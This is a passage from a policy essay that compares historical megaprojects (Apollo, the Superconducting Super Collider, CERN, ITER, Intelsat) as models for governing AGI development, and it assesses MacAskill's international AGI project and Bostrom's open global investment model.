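Apollo cost $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Adjusted for inflation, spending peaked in 1966. Spending from 1963 to 1967 came to about $15 billion, far more than Kennedy had estimated. NASA's budget had been shrinking for three years when the first astronauts walked on the Moon. Part of that decline was normal, because developing a rocket costs more than building and flying another one. Apollo got most of its money early, when the engineers faced the hardest problems.

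Webb protected the programme by political means. In 1963 he projected that NASA would need more than $35 billion through 1970, which left room for Congress to cut his requests without stopping the landing. Congress also gave NASA "no-year" money, which the agency could carry over if it had not committed it by year's end. Webb lobbied for President Johnson's civil rights bill in 1964 and received Johnson's backing for NASA in return. After Kennedy was assassinated, Webb sometimes presented the landing as a tribute to him.

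Contracts also helped sustain Apollo. NASA spent 80 to 90 percent of its budget on outside goods and services, mainly from companies and universities. The number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff reached only about 36,000. Webb chose contractors partly because they already had skilled people, but the contract jobs also gave many members of Congress a local reason to vote for Apollo. The programme's survival depended on those jobs, the Soviet rivalry, and an administrator who knew how to trade favours, because no law guaranteed it.

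### Public opinion and the last flights

Apollo was less popular in its own time than people now remember. Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* cites a 1961 Gallup poll in which 33 percent supported Kennedy's goal and 58 percent opposed it. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius 2003) compiles polls from the rest of the decade. Most Americans consistently thought Apollo was not worth its cost, except in July 1969, when the first landing raised the share who thought it was worth the cost to 53 percent. In the summer of 1965, at the height of the spending, a third of the public wanted to cut the space budget and 16 percent wanted to increase it.

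Answers to poll questions depend heavily on the wording, and in October 1965 more than half of the public favoured sending people to the Moon. Still, the polls do not support the idea that voters demanded Apollo. Launius thinks politicians pursued it for Cold War reasons, as a substitute for military confrontation. The landing did not create public demand for going further, either. Just after it, Gallup found 39 percent in favour of trying to reach Mars and 53 percent against.

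These figures count against Leader's proposal that AGI development copy Apollo's "public engagement". Leader expects clear goals, communication and education to win acceptance. NASA had all of these, along with popular astronauts and live television, and most people still thought the programme cost too much. Approval came later. In a 2026 Ipsos poll, Americans agreed by 62 to 34 percent that the benefits of sending people into space are worth the costs (Edwards-Levy, *Would you go to the moon?*, CNN). Elected representatives can evidently carry out a project that most voters doubt and win approval for it decades later, but the same freedom would let them pursue a project that voters never accept.

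NASA had planned ten landing missions, from Apollo 11 to Apollo 20. In January 1970 it cancelled the last one to free a rocket for a space station, and in September, with its budget shrinking, it cancelled two more. Contractors had already built most of the hardware, and unused Moon rockets ended up as museum exhibits. The final mission, Apollo 17, flew in December 1972. NASA's next budget proposal stated that the programme had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required." The agency had hoped to go on to a lunar base and a mission to Mars, but it won approval only for a reduced version of its space shuttle. Kennedy had promised a landing before the end of the decade, and once NASA had achieved that, political leaders had no obligation to give it another goal.

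### The Super Collider, 1987–93

The Super Collider had no such public deadline. Physicists wanted to use it to smash beams of protons together at very high energy and look for new particles, above all the Higgs boson, which theory predicted but no one had seen. The beams would run through a 54-mile circular tunnel under farmland near Waxahachie, Texas. President Reagan approved the machine in January 1987. Its estimated cost was then $4.4 billion, according to the Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom’s Breadth of Discovering the God Particle*.

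Congress had cheaper options than building the collider, and *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, examined postponing the decision and joining CERN in building the Large Hadron Collider. Congress funded the American collider anyway, and its estimated cost rose. *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, traced the increase. The Department of Energy had proposed the project to Congress at $5.3 billion. By 1991 its estimate was $8.25 billion, excluding $1.2 billion that it expected others to pay. In June 1993 the GAO put the total above $11 billion and said no one could reliably estimate how far above.

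Limits on annual funding caused part of the overrun. In early 1993 the Clinton administration decided to spend less each year and extend construction. GAO calculated that limits on annual funding would add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion to the total, since a longer project has to pay its staff and overheads for more years. Opponents could then cite the higher total the next year. GAO also warned, according to AIP's science policy bulletin, that the collider might never be finished if funding stayed that low after 1997.

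In April 1992, when Congress had provided about $1.3 billion, GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) predicted that funding would become more secure as the investment grew. Congress ended the project within eighteen months. The House voted 280 to 150 to end it on 24 June 1993, but the Senate wanted to continue, and the conference committee included $640 million for construction in its compromise bill. On 19 October the House voted 282 to 143 to send the bill back with instructions to terminate the collider, according to AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993), and the Senate gave way. Congress kept the $640 million but redirected it to closing contracts and shutting down the site. The project had spent about $2 billion and dug 11 miles of tunnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider*.

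### Why Congress ended it

*Looking Back* (1993), which the American Institute of Physics published the week after the vote, found several causes. The first was rising cost estimates, at a time when members of Congress were under great pressure to reduce the budget deficit. Of the 113 newly elected representatives who voted in October, 81 voted against the collider, and many of them had promised voters they would cut spending. Foreign governments had contributed little. The laboratory had no accounting system that could track its spending accurately, so even small questionable expenses looked like part of a larger failure. Few members disputed the quality of the science. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican who helped lead the opposition, called it good science that the country could not afford.

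The bulletin also compares the collider with the planned space station, which had similar cost problems. The House had saved the station by a single vote the day before it rejected the collider in June. The station supported many more jobs, spread over more of the country. The collider was expensive enough to be a target, and its jobs were too few and too concentrated in Texas to save it. Webb had made sure that Apollo supported many jobs across the country.

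Historians have added longer-term causes. Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, emphasizes the end of the Cold War, which changed what Congress wanted from science. Later Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, argued that the project was more than American particle physicists could manage, and that they could have built a smaller collider much more easily. His report on a session of historians quotes Robert Crease's view that neither the department nor the contractor was ready for public scrutiny of nearly every major decision (Riordan). These explanations are compatible, since the country had less patience with a badly managed project once it no longer feared the Soviet Union, and a smaller machine would have given Congress less to cut. CERN, with steadier funding from its member states, built a smaller collider and found the Higgs boson in 2012.

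### The yearly vote as threat and check

The collider's fate is a serious warning for a thirty-year project. The physicists had to win the argument for the collider every year, and a single loss was enough to end it. Closing the site destroyed most of the value of what the government had bought, and the team scattered. Robinson (2015), in *The great high-energy write-off*, counts 10,000 person-years of work lost along with the $2 billion. A later Congress that wanted to revive the collider would have had to reassemble the team.

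Annual votes do not always end long projects, though. NASA's Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule have survived several presidents and changes of destination, from asteroids to Mars to the Moon. Artemis, the current programme to return astronauts to the Moon, has cost about $6 billion a year since 2017 (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). For most of that time Congress gave it roughly the same amount each year, regardless of the engineering problems. Artemis has already lasted longer than Apollo took to reach the Moon, and it has yet to land anyone. Jobs and steady contracts can apparently keep a programme alive without securing enough money to finish it quickly.

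The October 1993 vote was also democracy working as designed. Auditors published their findings, members debated them publicly, and the full House overruled a small group of appropriations negotiators who had tried to save the project. Congress can protect a project from a president in the same way. In January 2026, it rejected nearly all of the White House's proposed 24 percent cut to NASA.

However, control over funding gives legislators only crude control over a project. One member of the House subcommittee that funded physics told an official that "we don't know a damn thing" about the programmes he had described. Members who cannot judge the work can still see whether it is over budget, so their decisions tend to depend on cost. An annual vote on the total budget would therefore favour a public project that built a dangerous AI system within budget over one that overspent because its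 managers had added safety tests. Legislators would need their own technical advisers, and hearings on what the system could do as well as what it cost.

### The case for an Apollo for AI

Chessen and Martell (2025) make the fullest argument for Apollo over the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. Their article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, replies to the US-China Commission's call for a project to race to AGI. Matt Chessen is a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They think AGI will be useful in so many fields that applying it widely matters more than inventing it first. People will only adopt technology they trust, they argue, and a secret military project would lose that trust from the start. They cite nuclear power as a warning. They count only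 11 deaths from it in the United States in 70 years, yet its growth there slowed dramatically, which they blame on its association with the bomb and on fear of radiation.

Apollo, by contrast, was civilian and largely open, and it produced skills and technology that others could use. NASA paid for scholarships, and Martell's mother took a mathematics degree through one in 1962. The strongest evidence of technical benefit concerns computer chips. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) reports that Apollo and the Minuteman missile programme used more than 95 percent of the chips made in 1965. These orders let a young industry learn to make chips well enough to enter the much larger commercial market by the end of the decade. Minuteman carried nuclear warheads, however, so military demand also contributed to this benefit.

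An Apollo for AI, as Chessen and Martell describe it, would do seven things:

- spread AI through education and local advisers for small businesses, modelled on the offices that brought new methods to farmers
- build practical applications in areas such as health care, teaching and cyber defence
- fund technical approaches that companies neglect
- pay for research on safety and security
- collect national datasets, including records of how experts solve real problems
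- expand energy production, nuclear power in particular
- conduct diplomacy that presents AGI as a peaceful scientific effort, to avoid a militarised race with China

Most of these would be worth funding separately, and several would fill gaps in private research. But together they are more like a broad industrial policy than like Apollo, which had one visible goal and a deadline. No one could say exactly when AI had spread widely enough through the economy, so voters would have no simple way to hold the programme's managers to account.

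A project with the single goal of reaching AGI would face a different problem. The Apollo precedent suggests that funding and political attention would fall soon after it succeeded. This did little harm after the Moon landings because the equipment NASA left behind needed no supervision. A powerful AI system would still need guarding and testing, so Congress would have to arrange separate funding for that work before the project reached its goal.

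Apollo was also less peaceful in purpose than Chessen and Martell suggest. In April 1961 Kennedy asked his advisers for a space programme with dramatic results "in which we could win". The contest was safer than an arms race because the Soviet Union lost only prestige when Apollo 11 landed. China might reasonably see an American lead in AGI as a military danger, whatever the programme is called. Openness could still reduce suspicion by letting outsiders see what the Americans were building, but it would also make the work easier to copy.

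### Buying launches from private firms

NASA later showed that a government can direct a programme without owning the spacecraft. During Apollo, companies built the rockets to NASA's requirements and NASA owned and operated them. From 2006, NASA instead helped fund spacecraft that companies would develop and own, and then bought flights on them. SpaceX first delivered cargo to the International Space Station in 2012 and astronauts in 2020. These contracts had fixed prices, so a company that overspent bore the loss.

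Supporters of public direction with private supply can cite NASA's purchase of crew capsules as proof that it works. NASA decided where the spacecraft would go, set the safety requirements and paid for results. Buying from two companies proved essential when Boeing's capsule had trouble on its first crewed flight in 2024 and NASA brought the astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule. Boeing has had to absorb losses of more than $2 billion on the programme. A government could buy AI in the same way, by specifying what a model must do, refusing any that failed its tests and keeping several suppliers.

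The less favourable reading is that the state became dependent on one firm. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's owner Elon Musk said he would retire the capsule that carried American crews to the station. He withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA had no other American spacecraft ready to replace it. It is also unclear how widely the method can be applied. In 2019, Dreier saw little reason to assume that private partners could match past programmes for a fraction of the cost. The New Atlantis points out that private space companies mostly launch and service satellites, while missions to the Moon and beyond still depend on the state.

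Both readings describe real features of the arrangement, and which one fits better depends on how much the seller needs the buyer. In 2006 hardly anyone except governments wanted to send people or cargo to a space station, so NASA could set demanding terms. AI companies have hundreds of millions of other customers. A purchasing agency could insist on safer models for its own use, but a company that disliked the conditions could do without the contract. To control what companies sell to everyone else, a government would need the power to license or forbid models, and it doesn't get that power by buying them.

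### Apollo's budget and the AI companies' spending

A public project to outbuild these companies would need an enormous budget. Chessen and Martell put Apollo at about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year), or $100 billion a year today. That share is right for Apollo's expensive middle years. In 1966 the program cost $3.33 billion, or 0.41 percent of an American GDP of about $815 billion. If American GDP in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion, the same share would be about $130 billion a year.

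Dreier calculated the whole programme's cost in each year as a share of GDP, then applied those shares to 2019 GDP. The total was $641 billion, or about 3 percent of 2019 GDP. The same percentage of a $32 trillion GDP is about $960 billion. The spending was spread over fourteen annual budgets, so it averaged only about 0.2 percent of GDP a year.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investments in 2026, mostly on data centres and their equipment (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). In July, Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon and Alphabet had raised their plans further.

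| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Apollo's peak year, adjusted only for inflation (2025 dollars) | About $42 billion |
| Apollo's peak year, at the same share of GDP in 2026 | About $130 billion |
| All of Apollo, at the same share of GDP in 2026 | About $960 billion |
| Four companies' planned capital spending in 2026 | About $725 billion |

Four companies therefore planned to spend a share of the economy more than five times Apollo's at its peak. Their spending in that single year would equal about three-quarters of the whole Apollo programme's cost, when that cost is also adjusted for the size of the economy. In 2024, Cuéllar and colleagues could still describe private investment in AI as roughly comparable in size to Apollo. A government that now spent on Apollo's scale would invest much less in AI than the companies, unless it also took over or restricted what they were building. Its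 money would make much more difference in work that companies have little reason to fund, such as independent testing and safety research. At $130 billion a year, such a programme would spend about three hundred times what the Department of Energy reportedly spent on the Genesis Mission in its first year.

The two kinds of spending are not exactly comparable. The four companies' totals cover investment worldwide, including Amazon's warehouses and computers that run ordinary websites. They count only capital spending, so they omit researchers' salaries, while the Apollo figure covers wages and operations as well as buildings. They also leave out what OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies spend themselves. Correcting for these differences would change the ratio, but probably not which side is larger.

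The comparison also leaves out who can stop the spending. Congress could end Apollo by not renewing its annual appropriation, as it did with the Super Collider. The companies' money comes from customers, lenders and shareholders, who may withdraw it if profits disappoint but have no duty to consider anyone else's safety. Voters can influence that spending only through laws and taxes, which have to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, so private development continues unless Congress acts.

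## CERN and Intelsat

CERN and Intelsat each belonged to many states, so no single legislature could end them with a budget vote, as Congress ended the Super Collider. CERN's members have one vote each and pay according to their national income. Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, gave most of the votes to the countries that used it most. People who want an international AI project usually model it on one of the two.

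### CERN's rules

CERN took about four years to set up. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, passed a resolution in 1950, and an agreement of February 1952 created a provisional council. Governments began signing the convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reproduces the main documents.

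Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory may do only basic research. It may not do military work, and it must publish its results or make them generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. Each member state has one vote in the Council, which appoints the director-general and adopts the budget. Most decisions require a simple majority, the budget requires two-thirds of the states voting, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. A state that falls about two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote.

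Every three years the Council sets each state's contribution based on its average net national income. According to CERN's figures, Germany's share in 2026 is 20.4 percent of the members' total, about 252 million Swiss francs, and Estonia's is 0.17 percent, about 2 million. Germany and Estonia have one vote each, although Germany pays more than 120 times as much.

The large contributors eventually won some protection in 1994, when the Council added a second test for the annual budget. The states in favour must also contribute at least 70 percent of the money (CERN 1994). Germany paid 22.5 percent at the time, so it could block a budget if joined by states that together paid just over 7.5 percent.

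### Paying for the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Council approved the Large Hadron Collider on 16 December 1994, fourteen months after Congress cancelled the American collider in Texas. The members would not raise CERN's budget, so they planned to build the collider in two stages, with a weaker version in 2004 and the full one in 2008. It would go into a 27-kilometre tunnel that CERN had already dug for an earlier machine, which avoided the large cost of tunnelling that the Texas project had faced. Chris Llewellyn Smith, CERN's director-general, called the decision a 20-year commitment.

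Governments reduced their commitment within two years. In 1996 Germany insisted on cutting its contribution by 8.5 percent, according to Times Higher Education's *Collider on cash course* (1996). The other members decided that any reduction should apply to all members, and CERN (1996) announced cuts of 7.5 percent for 1997, rising to 9.3 percent from 2001. But the Council protected the collider's funding, let managers spread the payments until 2008, and decided to finish the machine in a single stage by 2005. CERN's staff received 2.5 percent less basic salary in return for extra leave.

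Money from non-member countries allowed CERN to build the collider in a single stage. According to CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider*, the cancellation of the Super Collider helped, because it left CERN's machine without a competitor and gave the managers a reason to approach countries that had taken part in the Texas project. Japan, India, Russia and Canada contributed. In December 1997 the United States agreed to provide $531 million, and CERN made it an observer on its Council.

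In 2001 CERN's managers revealed that the Large Hadron Collider's costs had risen 850 million Swiss francs above its budget of 2.6 billion, which included no reserve for unexpected expenses. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) reported that the British and German delegates, who had received no warning, reacted angrily. Member states did not welcome a request for 4 percent more money. CERN then cut programmes that did not directly support the collider and began keeping detailed spending records, according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002). It also borrowed 300 million euros from the European Investment Bank to finish construction, as CORDIS's *CERN to receive 300 million euro loan for development of Hadron Collider* reported.

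The first beam went round the tunnel on 10 September 2008. Nine days later a faulty connection damaged 600 metres of the machine, and research did not begin until 30 March 2010, about five years after the date the Council had set in 1996.

Although the members cut CERN's income soon after approving the collider, the treaty kept any one government from cancelling the project alone and let CERN delay payments, borrow, or take money from its other experiments when a year's budget fell short. This badly hurt the physicists whose experiments closed. CERN also had an easier task than the Super Collider's managers in Texas, because its overrun was about a third of the original budget, whereas the estimate for the Super Collider had more than doubled. The survival of CERN's collider therefore does not prove that the Council would have tolerated an overrun as large as the American one.

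CERN is already planning its next accelerator. Jorgen D'Hondt, director of the Dutch physics institute Nikhef, expects the proposed machine to serve physicists for the rest of this century, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*.

### ITER and contributions in kind

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has had much longer delays. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The European Union is responsible for five-elevenths of the project and each of the others for one-eleventh. They provide almost 90 percent of the machine as manufactured parts rather than cash, according to ITER (2026), and share all the intellectual property. Supplying parts appeals to governments because they can spend the money at home and give their own companies experience with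 the technology. But parts from many countries have to fit together, and the central organisation cannot easily change a supplier that a member government has chosen.

Under the schedule adopted in 2024, ITER will start operating in 2034 instead of 2025. It will not use the full deuterium-tritium fusion fuel until 2039. The delay will cost another 5 billion euros, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Director-general Pietro Barabaschi would not give a total cost, because in-kind contributions made it too complex to work out. These contributions explain only part of the delay. A presentation by Becoulet also lists poor quality, trouble with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans.

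ITER's performance has since improved, and in November 2025 it reported that its measures of schedule and cost performance had been above target for two years. Chinese, Russian and American representatives were still meeting on its council in June 2026, according to ITER (2026). Rival states can evidently keep a joint project going despite bad relations, at least when none of them expects a military advantage from it soon.

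### Intelsat and Comsat

President Kennedy announced a global system of communications satellites on 25 May 1961, in the same speech in which he asked for the Moon landing. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own network, which officials expected to serve mainly rich countries. The government wanted satellites that would also reach developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, covers this history in detail.

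In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with half its shares set aside for telecommunications carriers and half for the general public. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat raised $200 million from its first share sale. It held the American stake in Intelsat and managed the satellite system, while other companies built the satellites under competitive contracts.

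The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed Intelsat's interim agreement in August 1964. Each member's votes and investment followed its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and limits on new members' votes kept its share from ever falling below 50.5 percent. It could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5 percent of the votes, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it for good. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

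The negotiators moved quickly because they left the hardest arguments for later. The United States accepted that its power would shrink when the members wrote a permanent agreement, and in return it controlled the early choices, such as the type of satellite. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and Intelsat covered the world by 1969. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management away from Comsat, with a transition that lasted until 1979. It also gave countries a procedure for setting up separate systems.

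Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. This forced it to lower its prices in rich countries, and because its rules required it to charge every country the same prices, it had to lower them everywhere. The end of the Cold War also left the United States with much less interest in winning over developing countries. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, 37 years after the interim agreement.

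MacAskill and Hadshar treat Intelsat as proof that states can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. It is good evidence that they can do so quickly, but weaker evidence that a dominant state will give up power on schedule, because the United States expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. A government whose lead in AGI was growing would have less reason to honour a promise to share control, a possibility that Forethought acknowledges. Militaries also had separate satellites for secret messages, whereas a single AGI system might do both civilian and military work.

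In the 1960s the American government had developed much of the satellite technology and controlled all the rockets, but private companies now own nearly all the AI chips. The United States also depends more on its allies now, because chip factories currently have no substitute for the machines made by ASML, a Dutch company. This gives the allies more bargaining power, but it could also slow the negotiations. The Europeans settled quickly in 1964 partly because they had no satellites of their own to fall back on.

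### Three meanings of "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for three kinds of project.

- **Shared computing** gives scientists and companies access to computers that they could not afford alone. It overlaps with national schemes that fund models for public use.
- **Joint safety research** brings researchers together to test advanced models and find ways to control them, without necessarily building the most capable models themselves.
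- **Joint frontier development** makes an international laboratory responsible for building the most capable AI, in competition with companies or in place of them.

European Union plans have mostly focused on providing computing power. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, drew a comparison with CERN for a plan to put 20 billion euros into "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training models. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, a scheme to pool computing, data and funding for scientists who use AI. Neither plan created a new treaty organisation or gave governments control over what companies train. A 2024 report by the Centre for Future Generations had gone further and proposed a European laboratory that would develop advanced general-purpose models itself.

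CERN's rules on publishing results and avoiding military work suit a shared computing facility or a safety research project better than a frontier laboratory. Scientists who share computers can publish their results, and a new method for making models safe helps most when every developer can use it. But a frontier laboratory that had to publish its results would give dangerous models to anyone. It would also struggle to stay civilian, since armed forces could use the same general-purpose model.

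CERN's budget is also far too small to be a guide for a frontier AI laboratory. Judging by Germany's share, CERN's members pay about 1.2 billion Swiss francs in total in 2026, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend hundreds of times as much on capital investment that year. A frontier laboratory's members would have to agree on far larger payments, which would make how many votes each member gets much more contentious.

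In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) adds that an international staff, perhaps with diplomatic protections, would make it hard to protect models from spies. He doubts that such a laboratory could work as fast as a company or a national crash project. States would also need a separate, binding agreement to stop competing projects, both their own and their companies', and he thinks the political will for one is very questionable. He grants that a joint laboratory would probably be fairer than a purely American project and more acceptable to other great powers.

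### MacAskill's international project

MacAskill set out the most concrete design for joint frontier development in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note with a draft treaty. He calls the proposed organisation "Intelsat for AGI" and expects many of the details to be wrong. The project would build AGI and then superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

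The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, although it makes the most advanced chips, to improve the chance that China will join later. He assumes the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder. He admits that such a small group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but he thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any real say.

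| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies and individuals would have no votes. The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and approval from two-thirds of the founding members, which means the United States and at least five others. These decisions include which company develops the AI, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and which values the developers must build into it. For example, the AI must not be loyal to one country or person.

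The two-thirds vote may be a weak limit on the United States. If the project counts votes as a share of all equity, the United States needs almost 15 percentage points from others, nearly everything the other founders hold. But the 23 percent for later buyers carries no votes until countries buy it. If the project counts only voting shares, the United States would start with more than two-thirds, even if the 10 percent for countries in good standing carried votes. The only real check would then be the requirement that the founding members agree, which the draft treaty leaves out.

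The members would give the project a monopoly by banning anyone else from training a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (a measure of the total computing used). They could allow an exception if inspectors confirmed that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks it is worth it because a developer far ahead of everyone else could pause for months at the dangerous moments. The argument depends on the project using its lead to pause, and a majority of the votes could decide against pausing if the question did not count as major.

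Countries outside the project would have a reason to cooperate. Those that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use that AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI trade with countries that kept training frontier models.

To keep the United States from seizing the project, MacAskill would put half of the computing in other founding countries. If this proves technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The founders' leaders would also have switches to shut down the data centres, but MacAskill does not say how many leaders would have to agree. If one were enough, New Zealand could halt the whole project, but if all had to agree, the United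 States could block a shutdown aimed at itself. Bostrom describes a way to set the threshold in between, in which data centres keep running only while a minimum number of countries send them coded messages. The host country would have its own engineers and soldiers on the site, so any such device would still have to withstand their attempts to remove it.

MacAskill compares his design with three alternatives and tentatively prefers it to all of them:

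- **An American government project** would be simpler to run and perhaps easier to keep secure. His main objection is that it could let one government use AI to establish a dictatorship. He thinks a coalition would be safer because each member fears domination by the others and would insist on checks. It would also have more legitimacy and could combine the resources of several countries to gain a larger lead.
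- **Private development under regulation** would spread power more widely and probably produce more innovation. However, companies would keep racing one another, which would leave less time to deal with AI that does not do what its makers intend. He also expects a government-backed project to protect its models better against theft.
- **A project under the United Nations** would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, which would reduce the risk of a race or a war. He thinks it is less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could get stuck in the Security Council.

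His main worries about his own design are bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power, especially in comparison with well-regulated companies.

The United States would need a reason to join. MacAskill lists benefits such as shared costs, foreign researchers and secure supplies of chips. Allies could also apply pressure by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. He concedes that governments are far from making such threats today, but expects them to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and fear that whoever builds it could dominate them.

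One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading. Encryption and a small membership partly address this objection. But a project with nine founders gives spies nine governments to target, and Soviet agents stole the design of the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project, which was much more closed.

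### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom would leave AGI with companies, regulate them and let people all over the world buy shares. His most detailed version has a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp, and works as follows:

1. An existing or new company, based in the United States, sells its shares on a public stock exchange.
2. Individuals, investment funds and governments around the world buy them. Rivals of the United States may invest too, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for any one country.
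3. Different types of share carry different numbers of votes, such as 1, 10 or 1,000. Anyone may buy the ordinary type, but the company can reserve types with more votes for its founders or for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI.
4. Cooperating governments help the company get far ahead, through subsidies or restrictions on its competitors, and allow it to buy them.
5. The company gives its board stronger powers of oversight than usual, and charities with a mission to benefit humanity acquire some of the shares.
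6. The American government regulates the company. It can ban unsafe products, vet technical staff, and stop work on more advanced models until they meet safety standards.
7. The company uses legal devices to make expropriation difficult, and American leaders promise not to nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes. Ideally they write these promises into laws and treaties.
8. The company spreads its data centres over several countries, so that no government can seize them all.

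The model also works with several competing companies. Governments would then not favour one or help it buy the rest. Bostrom takes no position on which version is better. Competition would limit the power of any one company, but a single company could slow down without being overtaken by a less careful rival.

He argues for the model largely on grounds of speed. Treaties take years, while stock exchanges, company law and property rights already exist, and courts know how to enforce them. When he wrote in June 2025, Alphabet and Meta already had public shareholders, so governments could move towards his model in small steps. Intelsat's history supports his point about speed, since even its unusually quick founders needed two years to get from the American law to the interim agreement. Negotiators who started in January 2027 and matched that pace would finish in January 2029, which could be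 too late if AGI arrives as soon as the most aggressive forecasts suggest.

Bostrom also expects that AI could improve faster than officials can draft regulations, so good decisions would depend on the people in charge at the time. He therefore suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or even a public-private partnership. These arrangements would bring the model closer to the state control he wants to avoid, and he accepts that shareholders would then need more protection.

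Wide ownership is also meant to reduce conflict. A government that owns part of AGI Corp has less to lose if the company succeeds, so it has a little less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Wealthy and powerful people who own shares have a personal reason to resist if their own government tries to seize the company. Bostrom thinks this might matter at the margin, or if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous, but he does not claim that it would persuade China to give up its own AI programme now.

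MacAskill and Bostrom both want to prevent any one government from controlling AGI, and both would place data centres abroad to help prevent this. MacAskill relies on other governments to restrain the United States, whereas Bostrom relies mainly on shareholders and the courts. Bostrom's model needs no public money and would suit the existing companies better. He acknowledges that an intergovernmental project might look more legitimate. Its foreign members could also shield their profits from American taxes more easily.

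### Fairness and the founders' gains

Bostrom argues that his model is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership.

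The comparison is less favourable to Bostrom's model than it looks. His estimate covers shares in general, but founders and early investors own much more of the leading AI companies than they do of the stock market as a whole. It also leaves out special shares with up to 1,000 votes each, which could give a small group control even if millions of people shared the profits. The Gini coefficient also doesn't capture a difference in who has a say, since an American with no savings can vote in elections but would have no vote in AGI Corp. Bostrom answers that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to buy them, and that taxes on the company would pay for public services in many countries.

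Critics have objected more strongly to the founders' gains. They argue that the people who founded and first financed AGI companies increased the risk of catastrophe, and that the model would reward them with enormous wealth and influence over the future. A public share sale could raise the value of their holdings. Some critics would accept the model if the companies first diluted the founders' voting shares and put most of the new money into safety research. Others would hold the companies liable for the harm they cause and require them to insure against it, because a disaster could cost more than any company could pay.

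Defenders reply that the founders invested under the existing rules and that governments should be slow to confiscate property after the fact. A government could still tax the very largest gains at higher rates, provided they stayed well below 100 percent. Defenders also see divided power as a safeguard, because a dangerous project could go ahead only if both the company and the government agreed, whereas in a national project the government could decide alone.

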